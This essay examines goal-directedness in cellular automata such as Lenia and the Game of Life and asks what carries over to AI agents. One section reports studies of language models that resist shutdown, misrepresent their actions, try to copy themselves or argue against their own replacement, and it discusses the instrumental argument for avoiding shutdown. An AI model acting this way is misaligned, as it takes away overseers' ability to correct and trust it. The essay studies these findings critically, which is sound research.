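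Cool and colleagues tested four creatures from Chan's catalogue in ten environments. Each creature started at the centre, facing each of 360 directions in turn, and each run lasted 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions:

- **O2u**, the familiar Orbium, travels straight until its cells' kernels overlap a hidden region. It then turns away, more strongly as it gets closer, and does best when it approaches at an angle. It survived the longest on average.
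- **K6s** often slides along the edge of a region instead of turning away at once, and it can withstand long periods of being partly hidden.
- **K4s** also follows edges and shoots off in a new direction at the end. When it meets a region head-on, it sometimes collapses into an oscillating shape and re-emerges going the other way.
- **S1s** dies when it runs into a hidden region.

Cool and colleagues call the avoidance "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown, but they don't think the creatures represent danger. The kernel extends beyond the creature's body, so a hidden region changes the averages, and therefore the creature's shape, before the body reaches it.

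The tracks alone could be misleading, because a creature that dies at the edge of a region leaves a short track and one that happens to turn leaves a long one. The survivors would therefore look like skilled navigators even if they had turned by chance. In a further experiment, Cool and colleagues showed the turning directly by placing a permanent hidden patch, three cells by three, at each position in a creature's body, one position per run. Patches on the right side generally turned the creature left, and patches on the left turned it right.

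#### Why form recovers and heading changes

Their explanation starts from the fact that Lenia's rule treats all directions alike, apart from small effects of the square grid. If *F* is one step of the rule and ρ is a rotation, then

$$F(\rho A) = \rho F(A).$$

If a creature can travel north, the same creature turned by 90 degrees can travel east. The attractor, the set of states that the system settles into, therefore contains the creature at every position and heading. After a disturbance, the creature can recover its form by returning to any of these states, so its heading may change.

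A free heading isn't enough, because S1s has one too. A disturbance must also change the heading before it kills the creature. On the Orbium's body, the places where a patch causes a turn lie in front of the places where a patch is fatal, so an approaching region usually affects the turning places first. On S1s, most of the front is fatal. K6s has no fatal places at this patch size, and it turns only weakly.

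The places that cause large turns border on the fatal ones. Every creature that turned sharply went through a long recovery in which its shape was badly distorted, though many such recoveries produced hardly any turn. Cool and colleagues infer that these recoveries pass near the boundary of the basin of attraction, but they have not mapped the boundary. If they are right, a creature that no disturbance could bring near that boundary would also navigate poorly.

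The shape of the basin explains how the creatures can change heading, but not why they turn away from the hidden regions rather than towards them. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of the turn "could have been otherwise".

#### How much recovery this shows

These results support the claim that some patterns return to their form without a world model, except in the trivial sense that an observer can ascribe one to any good regulator. But the measure of recovery is loose because it ignores where a creature's active cells are. It sorts the cells' values from highest to lowest and compares the list with a typical one. Cool and colleagues report that the measure still reliably distinguishes an intact creature from an empty grid, an explosion or a different creature.

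The result also depends on treating the Orbium's form as the target. If the target were a fixed course, every change of direction that saved an Orbium would count as a failure.

Sometimes a disturbed system becomes stable again without returning to its earlier form. In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) studied a relative of Lenia in which moving particles replace the cells. In 100 runs with 200 particles each, the particles settled into three kinds of stable arrangement. When Horibe and colleagues stretched each arrangement to twice its width, the particles converged on a rotating form called the rotor, whatever form they had before.

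### The marble in the bowl

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) defends the claim that a goal consists in returning to a state. It interprets a goal as an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium, such as a living cell, and so needs a continual supply of energy. The system automatically compensates for disturbances as long as it stays within the basin of attraction, and it needs no intention or intelligence to do so.

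The biologist Daniel McShea describes two signs of goal-directedness in *Upper-directed systems* (2012). Persistence here means returning to a course after an error, and plasticity means finding the same course from different starting points. McShea argues that organisms looking for food, thermostats and torpedoes all show both because each moves within a larger structure that directs it.

But a marble in a bowl also shows both signs. It rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if someone pushes it. Bedau argues in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the marble has no goal, and that theories of this kind can't explain why. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, who defended such a theory, admitted that if everything like the marble counted, the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process and so be useless for telling them apart.

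One reply is to accept that the marble is goal-directed. An essay on McShea's theory, excerpted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, claims that the theory "even explains falling rocks". Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as internal control*, distinguish goal-directed things from agents, which must also have the right kind of internal organisation and some control over themselves. Cool and colleagues similarly suggest placing marbles, Lenia creatures and people on one scale by the complexity of their dynamics.

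This is consistent, but it makes the argument uninteresting. If a marble has a goal, then saying that trained agents may have stable goals only means that they may settle into some state, which is not what concerns people who worry about an AI system's goals.

Heylighen instead excludes the marble because it is a system running down to equilibrium. Cool and colleagues object that this also excludes Lenia, which has no explicit energy. Their objection is fair if Lenia creatures should count. But excluding the marble this way is awkward for the argument from patterns to AI, because it also excludes the creatures and gliders that the argument starts from.

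#### Adding complexity, or value

Bedau tests six conditions that might exclude the marble as too simple, and finds that each either admits other systems without goals or excludes systems that have them. For example, requiring two independent restoring forces would exclude the marble but admit a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to be coordinated would exclude the way kidneys and muscles keep the water content of a mammal's blood steady, since each responds to the blood and not to the other.

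Requiring an indirect chain of causes doesn't help either. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length depends on the temperature. A machine adjusts the temperature according to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This chain is very indirect, but the pendulum still has no goal. Tugby (2024) finds a related difficulty with theories based on what a system would do in other circumstances. Such theories are hard to state without making them circular, trivial or open to counterexamples.

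Bedau's own answer is that goal-directedness depends on value. If the marble and bowl were an animal's organ of balance, the marble would roll exactly as before, but they would be part of a goal-directed system because the rolling would benefit the animal. Similarly, a plant and the whirlpool in an emptying bath both need water to last, but water is good only for the plant. A glider seems much more like the whirlpool than the plant.

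Bedau's account gives an intuitive result for marbles, but it would be a poor test for AI systems. Suppose a machine overcame every obstacle to covering the planet in paperclips, and this benefited nobody, including the machine. The account would give us no reason to say the machine had a goal, even though people want to detect exactly this kind of stability.

The attractor theory does better here. When a flipped sign sends Flint's robot to the top of the hill, the theory assigns it the goal "reach the top", which is the more useful description of what the robot will do next. This counts against Bedau's complaint that the theory gives a faulty system the wrong goal by counting whatever state the fault makes it seek.

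### What an attractor leaves out

Even if we accept attractors as goals of a kind, a creature that maintains itself has shown only one goal, its own survival. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an introduction to the subject by the research group CLEA, calls survival the "primary, universal goal". But a thermostat's goal is a warm room, and the thermostat does nothing to maintain itself. An AI agent's assigned goal is also usually outside the agent. The agent could stay intact and drop the goal, or finish the task and then be deleted.

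The idea of an attractor also doesn't cover pursuing an outcome by new means. A driver who finds a bridge closed may first drive away from the destination to reach another bridge. The Orbium's turns, which look a little like this, come from the same process that restores its shape. Nothing in that process would make the Orbium take the only way out of a trap if that route first led closer to a hidden region.

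An attractor also doesn't show how an agent trades one outcome against another. Suppose two AI agents both reliably deliver a report by Friday, but one would miss the deadline to avoid deleting a colleague's files, and the other would delete them. As long as the files never get in the way, the two agents end up in the same state from the same starting points, so they have the same attractor. They differ in how much of one outcome they would give up for another, which is most of what we want to know about an agent's goals.

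*It's about time*, a paper on dynamical systems and brain imaging, applies attractors to competing goals. The basin for a goal such as finding food must be shallow enough for the right stimulus to push the animal into another basin, because a hungry animal must still respond to predators to survive. This explains how an animal switches goals, but it doesn't by itself explain how the animal weighs a large meal against a small risk.

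A defender of the attractor view can reply that planning and weighing are also processes in a dynamical system. If the system's state includes the agent's memory and calculations, the driver's detour is just a path towards an attractor. Barandiaran and Rama develop a similar but richer account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, in which goals are temporary attractors linked as means and ends.

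I think this reply rescues the theory at the argument's expense.

 The more an agent's stability depends on memory and calculation, the less a creature without either can tell us about it.

### Three reasons why things last

Things can last because of filtering, selection or foresight, and the evidence from patterns bears on these very differently.

Filtering means that we only see patterns that haven't yet disappeared. Suppose that 99 of every 100 patterns that arise on a grid last ten steps and the other one lasts 1,000. If patterns arise at a steady rate, the number of each kind present at any moment is proportional to how often it arises times how long it lasts. That gives 990 for the short-lived kind and 1,000 for the durable kind, so about half of the patterns we see are durable, although only 1% of those that arise are.

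Gliders in the Game of Life are evidence of filtering. They form from random starting states, and we notice them because they hold together while most of the debris around them changes or disappears. No process selected them for surviving collisions, and they have no mechanism for predicting when a collision will happen.

Filtering works much less well for an AI system's goals, because an agent that has drifted from its goal keeps running. The agents we see therefore include some whose goals have changed. Users can select against these agents by no longer using them, but only if they notice the change.

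Selection means that a person or a procedure kept the things that lasted. Hamon's creatures and the neural cellular automata that regrow lizards are clear cases, and Chan's catalogue is a milder one. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* suggests how selection for one kind of stability can produce another. If training makes a pattern an attractor, the pattern has a basin around it and can already recover from some damage before it is trained with damage. The paper proposes that training with damage then widens this basin, extending an existing ability to recover.

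Cool's creatures fit this account, since Chan kept them for being stable and nobody selected them for avoiding hidden regions. Their avoidance was a by-product, and an unreliable one, since S1s from the same catalogue died. If a trained agent's goals are stable only as a by-product of its training, that stability could be just as unreliable.

Foresight is different in kind. A system may protect itself because it predicts that its goal would otherwise fail. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, summarise it: an agent has to keep operating to achieve almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to preserve themselves. Leaving aside the costs of resisting, the agent has a reason to avoid shutdown when

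$$P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{it keeps running}) > P(\text{goal achieved} \mid \text{it stops}).$$

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) emphasises that persistence through foresight requires no survival instinct. It does require the agent to compare two futures, and so to have a world model that covers its own shutdown. Neither a glider nor an Orbium makes this comparison. The conclusion that a stable goal needs no world model can therefore hold for persistence through filtering and selection, but not through foresight.

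### Looking for foresight in language models

An agent that protects its goal through foresight must first put its abilities to work for that goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how far language models do so:

$$GD = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of abilities} - \text{random result}},$$

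where each result is an average. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Suppose that random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, that the model's towers average 17 cm, and that it would reach 18 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. Its score is then 2/3. To estimate the 18 cm, the experimenters tested how well the model measured a block when that was its only task.

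Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

In another test, which resembles the experiments on damaged patterns, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that rebuilt more also scored higher on goal-directedness. Rebuilding shows that a model keeps to a task after a setback, but not that it would protect its ability to do the task. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals they set in the prompt, not any that training may have instilled.

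#### Reading plans from the activations

Behaviour alone can't distinguish a weak goal from a poor grasp of the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore looked inside GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through simple mazes towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

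Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the maze from the model's activations, and got about 70% of the squares right. On average, about 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the reconstructed map, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been errors about where things were. They also predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and all five of its next moves 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

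Showing foresight requires this kind of evidence, since it concerns what the model represents as well as what it does. But it doesn't yet show that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Altering the activations changed the model's choices only when the experimenters altered every layer at once. The mazes also contained no threat to the agent or its goal.

The observer's choice of goal also remains a problem. According to Arghal and colleagues, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Rajcic and Søgaard, argues that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are vague or underspecified, or when several agents interact.

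#### Models that favour themselves

Other experiments test self-preservation directly. Chin describes adversarial tests in which agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing or tried to copy themselves to other machines. Critics dispute what such results mean. Migliarini and colleagues note that one report of an agent resisting shutdown may reflect conflicting instructions rather than the agent's own goal.

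The paper's own test checks whether a model's recommendation changes with the role it is given. The model reads the benchmark scores of a deployed system and a slightly better candidate replacement, then recommends whether to switch. It does this once in the role of the deployed system and once in the role of the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the deployed system in the first role and replacing it in the second.

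Across 23 models and 1,000 scenarios, the rate ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it exceeded 40% for most models. Models often invented drawbacks to switching when they played the deployed system, then dismissed those drawbacks when they played the candidate to replace it.

This is clear evidence of bias, but weaker evidence of foresight. An agent that cared only about the job would step aside for a candidate that would do it better. More reasoning also reduced the bias, from 69.8% to 37.9% in one model. If the bias came from working out the consequences of replacement, we might expect more reasoning to strengthen it. The models may simply have argued for whichever side they were assigned.

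Language models may also be imitating people. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and attributes this to the large amount of human writing about survival. Wording that varies with the prompt fits this explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and rated both agency and self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness, which a model would need in order to recognise that someone was about to shut it down. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the most recent ones.

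#### A test that could tell them apart

Foresight makes more specific predictions than imitation does, because it ties resistance to what would happen to the goal:

| Situation | If the agent acts from foresight about its task | If it imitates human talk of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would leave the task unfinished | Resists | Resists |
| A successor will finish the task equally well | Has no reason to resist | May still resist |
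| The task is complete | Has no reason to resist | May still resist |
| Staying on would ruin the task | Helps to shut itself down | May still resist |

One of Migliarini and colleagues' results is relevant to the second row. The bias shrank when they described the successor as a continuation of the model, and grew when they described it as a competitor. This is consistent with the models expecting a continuation to share their goals, but also with the models favoring whatever the prompt identified as "self".

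To separate these explanations, experimenters could keep the description of the successor fixed and change only whether the successor will finish the task. They could then look in the agent's activations for its prediction about the task and alter that prediction. If the resistance depends on foresight, an agent made to expect its successor to succeed should stop resisting.

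## Lessons that people argue do carry over

An experiment like that couldn't be run on a glider, because a glider makes no predictions to alter. Researchers have nevertheless proposed that several lessons from cellular automata hold for trained AI systems, though some of these lessons depend on the analogy far more than others.

A full transfer claim has four premises: a pattern persists under certain disturbances, some mechanism explains this, trained agents have an equivalent mechanism, and they meet similar disturbances in use. How many of these a claim needs depends on what it takes from the grid:

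- An existence proof shows that something is possible. Gács's one-dimensional automaton refuted the conjecture that noise must eventually erase whatever such a system stores. Only the first premise matters here, because one counterexample is enough. But a counterexample doesn't tell us how common such systems are, or whether training produces them.
- A method of measurement needs none of the premises. People can copy Beer's way of testing a glider even if networks give completely different results, provided that the method works on a network at all.
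- A claim about a mechanism needs the first three. For example, someone might say that an agent survives scattered faults because it holds many copies that outvote them, as Gács and Reif's automaton does. If the claim is about what will happen in use, it needs the fourth premise too.
- A numerical estimate needs all four, and the disturbances must match almost exactly, because a robustness figure depends on how often each one occurs.

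The main proposals concern methods, mechanisms and theorems. None of them carries a number across.

### Robustness against retargetability

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target without breaking it. For example, changing a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase can make it put the vase somewhere else. No microscopic change can give a new target to a ball rolling into a valley. A tree is in between, because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

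Krakovna and Kumar turned this idea into a definition for the Game of Life. Let 𝒢 be a set of possible goals, each of them a property of the grid:

A pattern *p* is retargetable for a set of properties 𝒢 if there is one set of contexts *C* such that, for every property *P* in 𝒢, a small change to *p* gives a pattern *q* that is robust for *P* within *C*.

One of their examples is a glider gun in the middle of the board. Each of the four goals is to have a glider in a different quadrant, and a quarter turn of the gun switches from one goal to the next. The contexts are still lifes placed clear of the gun and its line of fire in all four orientations. A quarter turn is easy to describe but changes many cells, so whether it counts as small depends on how we measure change.

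Their other example is a Turing machine, a pattern that runs a computation on whatever input someone writes on its tape. Each goal is the result for a different input. Only the input differs between goals, so the change is small by every measure they consider.

Krakovna and Kumar speculate that robustness and retargetability conflict, but leave open how strongly. A context can contain something that later reaches the pattern and makes the small change that retargets it. If the altered pattern then brings about a state incompatible with the original goal, the original pattern wasn't robust in that context. For instance, the Turing machine isn't robust in contexts that overwrite its input.

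Trained models show something similar. Developers rely on adapting one pre-trained model to many purposes, and anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure for a purpose the developers would reject. For the similarity to extend to the mechanism, trained models must have something that a small change can redirect. Betley's experiments support that premise fairly well, since training on insecure code changed a model's answers to unrelated questions.

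Whether this conflict arises depends on which contexts *C* includes. A person can retarget a metapixel by moving an eater, but nothing moves the eaters in an undisturbed array of metapixels, so the metapixel is both retargetable and robust in that setting. Similarly, a developer who keeps a model's weights private can retrain the model, but outsiders can't.

This protection works less well for instructions. A user's new request and a stranger's misleading email both reach the agent as text, so an agent that ignored all new text would be robust but useless. The lesson holds in a narrower form: a system can't be robust in a setting that contains something able and likely to retarget it.

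The definition also doesn't imply that good and bad changes are equally easy. Chen and colleagues broke a model's safety training with only ten steps of harmful fine-tuning, but ten steps of training might not be enough to restore it.

### Lenia as a testbed

*Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, a 2022 post by Alex Altair, lists six pieces of alignment research that use Life. Life is simple and deterministic, and anything that acts in it is part of the world it acts on. But most collisions in Life destroy the patterns involved, which makes persistence awkward to study there.

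A reader of Altair's post suggested using continuous automata such as Lenia instead of Life, because they seem to support tougher and more complex patterns. They can also be differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change to the rule would alter the outcome and use gradient descent to search for interesting behaviour. The reader proposed looking for a measure that picks out "agents" automatically, optimizing for it, and seeing whether the results look like agents to people. The reader admitted to being motivated largely by fascination with these automata.

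This proposal is about method, so it doesn't depend on Lenia's creatures working like language models. Hamon's search supports it, since gradient descent found far more moving creatures than random search did with the same number of simulations.

One objection is that researchers don't understand Lenia well enough to use it as a reference. In *Visualizing the Structure of Lenia Parameter Space*, Hudcová, Dušek and colleagues (2026) call the theoretical understanding of Lenia very limited. Their open questions include what counts as a soliton (a pattern that travels while keeping its form), how to detect solitons automatically and which rules produce them. They have made some progress by sorting Lenia's behaviour into four types and mapping where each occurs for various kernels. But earlier work found a fractal structure in the space of rules, so a map at one resolution may miss detail that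 matters.

Scutium's sensitivity to the simulation's numerical settings is also a bigger problem if it is used as a testbed than if it is studied as a curiosity. Measurements of how a creature responds to damage may partly reflect those settings.

Automated search could also weaken one of the main attractions of grids, which is that people can work out why a pattern behaves as it does. *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, which proposes a world made of computer memory, lists ways the project could fail. The most likely is that only search will find successful agents, and nobody will understand them. The paper responds that people could still experiment on such agents, as psychologists do on humans. But people could also experiment directly on a trained network.

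Wentworth's work offers some evidence for studying neural networks directly, because the supposedly simpler system, Life, proved harder to analyse. Wentworth's natural abstractions are, roughly, summaries of part of a system that keep the information relevant to things far away from it. In *The Plan* (2022), Wentworth reports that two attempts to calculate such summaries in Life, one by Wentworth and one by Jeffery Andrade, basically failed, while a similar calculation in a network that generates images worked well. The comparison is imperfect, because the network experiment used a "local" version of the idea and Wentworth hadn't written up either result.

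Lenia's one remaining advantage over an image network is that nobody specifies in advance where its creatures end and their surroundings begin, so it is a reasonable choice for studying how such a boundary forms. For most other questions about trained networks, Lenia's similarity to a network is a reason to study the network directly instead.

### Rules that never lose information

Altair recommended reversible automata. Like Christiano, Altair points out that physics appears to be reversible, and so expects that we can learn more about optimization and agency in our universe from results about such automata.

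The Single Rotation Rule, one of Altair's examples, divides the grid into two-by-two squares. If a square contains exactly one live cell, that cell moves a quarter turn round the square. All other squares stay the same. At the next step, the division shifts by one cell in each direction and the process repeats. Turning the cells back undoes any step, so the rule loses no information. The number of live cells also never changes, so an object can break up but can't vanish entirely.

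Reversibility makes it easy to prove that when two spaceships collide on an otherwise empty board, something must eventually leave any finite region. If everything stayed inside a finite region after the collision, some state would eventually recur, because the region has finitely many states. Each state has only one possible past, so the history before the collision would have to repeat the same states and stay inside the region too. But the spaceships came from arbitrarily far away, which is a contradiction. Another reader of Altair's post, who had spent time with these automata, praised them for letting people prove facts about large patterns from a property of the underlying rule.

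Reversibility also makes optimization harder to define. Flint's definition of an optimizing system requires a target set much smaller than the basin of states that lead to it. A reversible rule never turns two different boards into the same board, as in the count for the smiley face, so no system can meet this requirement if both sets consist of complete states of a finite board. Life isn't reversible, so its eater doesn't face this limit. A board with an eater and an approaching glider ends up the same as a board with only the eater. A reversible eater would have to leave some trace of each glider elsewhere on the board. We could still call it an optimizer if the target concerned only the eater's own part of the board.

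Altair similarly concludes that a finite reversible world can't settle into the states an agent prefers in the long run, because it cycles through its accessible states and visits each equally often. A reader objected that an optimizer can choose the starting state and so determine which cycle the world follows. The disagreement is partly about words, because Altair, like Flint, uses "optimization" to mean movement towards a small set of states, while the reader meant a choice between possible futures.

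One reader asked why resemblance to physics should matter to alignment research at all. If it does matter, it is unclear how much resemblance to require. Another reader wanted relativity too, so that the same object could travel at different speeds. An undisturbed glider has only one speed.

For language-model agents, reversibility may be the wrong property to insist on. The hardware obeys physics, but the software constantly overwrites memory, and two different records can become identical once the scaffolding shortens them. At the level where the agent works, its world resembles Life more than a reversible automaton. Flint's program for the square root of two likewise discards its starting estimate, which lets it recover from a bad one. Reversible automata are therefore better for studying what physics allows an agent to do, but not necessarily for modeling how a software agent keeps its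 task.

### Theorems about things that come and go

Biehl hopes for theorems about systems that arise inside a larger system, maintain themselves for a while and disappear. Living organisms and AI agents both fit that description, and gliders are the closest analogue Biehl knows of in a world with exact rules. A mathematical account of gliders could provide a setting for proofs about how people and AI systems interact.

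The conclusion of such a proof would hold for any AI system that satisfied its assumptions, no matter how little the system resembled a glider. The argument therefore wouldn't rely on analogy, and checking those assumptions would replace the third premise.

#### Why the simple division fails

The obvious way to start is to divide Life into two machines, one for the glider, with state *v*, and one for its environment, with state *e*. Each machine sends the other a signal, and each updates using its own state and the signal it receives:

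$$v_{t+1} = \nu\big(\beta(e_t),\,v_t\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = \eta\big(e_t,\,\alpha(v_t)\big).$$

The function β gives the signal from the environment, and α gives the signal from the glider. Together the two machines should behave exactly like the whole grid.

One problem is that this division is permanent, while gliders form and break up. Another is that no function can determine "the" glider's state from the grid. In Biehl's example of two gliders 17 steps apart, the answer depends on which one we have been following, and the present grid doesn't record that.

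#### Gliders as molecules

Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, avoid both problems by treating patterns as molecules that take part in reactions. An observer decides which shapes to look for and where, which reactions are possible, and which of them occur in each state of the grid. If φ(*x*) lists the patterns in grid *x*, *h*(*x*) is the next grid and θ(*x*) lists the reactions between the two, then these choices must satisfy

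$$\varphi(x) = \operatorname{src}(\theta(x)), \qquad \varphi(h(x)) = \operatorname{tgt}(\theta(x)).$$

In words, the reactions must use up exactly the patterns present now (src) and produce exactly those present at the next step (tgt).

Suppose a grid has three gliders and one is about to break up. We could describe the change as all three vanishing and two new ones appearing, which takes five reactions. If movement also counts as a reaction, two movements and one disappearance are enough. Biehl and Virgo call a description unambiguous if there is always exactly one way to use the fewest reactions. This holds for gliders because two of them can't both be close enough to an earlier glider to count as its next stage.

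The movement of a single live cell can't be traced uniquely, because a newly live cell has three live neighbours and any of them could be the one that "moved" there. Biehl and Virgo speculate that this is why people see gliders as moving objects but rarely describe single live cells that way.

The observer's choices still cause problems such as overcounting. If we look for gliders in four directions and two mirror-image forms, and use the same eight views to look for blocks, we count every block eight times because it looks the same in each view. Biehl and Virgo leave this as an open problem, and their definitions cover only finite systems so far.

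#### What a theorem would have to cover

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds Biehl and Virgo. Its *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists a project by them and Manuel Baltieri on combining physical and intentional descriptions of a system. So far, though, the chemistry of gliders describes them without proving anything about safety.

Generality may also make the resulting theorems less informative. The good regulator theorem by Virgo, Biehl and others covers so many systems that even a doorstop counts as having a model. A theorem that covered gliders, bacteria and software agents might be similarly uninformative about each.

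A more specific worry is that a theorem about self-maintenance would address the wrong failure. An agent can abandon its goal and still run without faults, and its scaffolding already provides a boundary between it and the world. The programme looks more useful for agents that start copies of themselves, merge their results and shut the copies down. It is unclear which agent is which in that case, so a language for describing things that appear, divide and vanish could help people state what they want to prove.

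### Mapping disturbances and their outcomes

Beer mapped a glider's responses by trying every arrangement of cells in a ring around it, and Cool's team mapped a Lenia creature's responses by hiding each of its parts in turn. Such maps are unusual even in artificial life, where *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* identifies very few studies that enumerate how a pattern's immediate surroundings could affect it. The argument for copying the practice is that a map shows where and how a system fails, which an average score hides.

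Cool and colleagues sorted the outcomes of each disturbance into three categories. They counted a creature as recovered once its average distance from its typical form, over five consecutive steps, fell within its normal range of variation, and as dead if almost nothing was left. The third category was for creatures that exploded or changed into another form. For those that recovered, they also recorded how long recovery took, how distorted the creature became and whether it ended up facing a new direction.

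Researchers could start a comparable map for an AI agent by making small edits to its notes and recording whether the agent returns to its task, stops working properly, or works competently on something else. The last two outcomes need separate categories because an agent can pursue a different goal without losing skill, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin.

Recovery time can reveal danger that a survival rate misses. For Flint's square-root program, zero is an edge of the basin, because small negative estimates lead to the negative root. To get within 1% of the answer, the program needs about 240 steps if it starts at 1, about 575 if it starts at 0.1 and about 1,150 if it starts at 0.001. A test that recorded only success would score all three the same, but the slow recoveries show that the edge is near. Cool and colleagues similarly saw that long, distorted recoveries tended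 to come from places next to fatal ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether language-model agents also slow down before they fail.

The main obstacle is the number of possible disturbances. Beer's test covered nearly 17 million arrangements, each needing only one step of Life. If an agent's record has 1,000 tokens and its vocabulary has 100,000, there are about 100 million ways to replace one token, only six times as many. There are about 5 quadrillion ways to replace two, and the agent would have to work through its task again for each one.

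Even Lenia is too large to map completely. Cool and colleagues define a creature's "cognitive basin" for one type of disturbance as the set of states that the disturbance can push it into and that it can recover from. Hiding cells is one type of disturbance, so it reveals only part of what a creature can survive. Cool and colleagues also can't yet predict from a rule alone whether its creatures will turn away from hidden regions.

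Network researchers already partly map how networks respond to perturbations, for example by deleting single weights or pushing activations in chosen directions. They could also adopt the artificial-life practice of recording the kind of failure and the course of each recovery. This lesson depends least on the analogy, since it would be good advice even if gliders and language models had nothing in common.

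### Clearer concepts and missing predictions

A sceptic can accept much of this and still say that grids have only helped people clarify concepts. Definitions of robustness and retargetability may be clearer than the words they replace, but they don't predict what a particular AI system will do. *Defining optimization*, a page by an agent-foundations research group, concedes that a formal definition settles whether something is an optimizing system but may not give anyone a practical way to find out. Krakovna and Kumar's definition of robustness, for example, requires success in every context in *C*, and nobody could test a language model in all of them. The group therefore also wants methods for estimating a system's target and robustness using approximations.

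Wentworth noticed a related danger in 2022. Theoretical work on abstraction had gone faster than expected, and its application slower. Wentworth called this a potential red flag that the theory was losing touch with reality, though the gap was still too small to cause much worry.

*The Plan* (2025) argues for putting theory first, because engineering tends to work well where people already understand the foundations, and trial and error seldom gets far unless theory has narrowed the search. Language models fit this view poorly, because engineers made them very capable without a good theory of how they generalize. A defender can answer that, without such a theory, nobody can confidently predict what the models will do in a new situation.

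That defence supports theory in general, but not the use of grids specifically. *The Plan* proposes to get feedback by checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems, which doesn't require a Life simulator. Grids do make mistakes faster to find. For example, Krakovna and Kumar's first definition implied that every finite pattern is an optimizing system, and they could see this from a few stray cells on a board.

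If the tension between robustness and retargetability carries over to networks, then among models of similar ability, those that need fewer training examples to adopt a wanted goal should also need fewer to adopt an unwanted one. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning many models towards both kinds of goal and comparing the numbers of examples needed. If the numbers were unrelated, this version of the lesson would fail for networks.

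Anyone familiar with fine-tuning could probably have thought of that experiment without studying cellular automata, as a sceptic may point out, but the definition does contribute one detail of the design. It uses the same set of contexts for every goal, so the experimenter should test both goals in the same situations.
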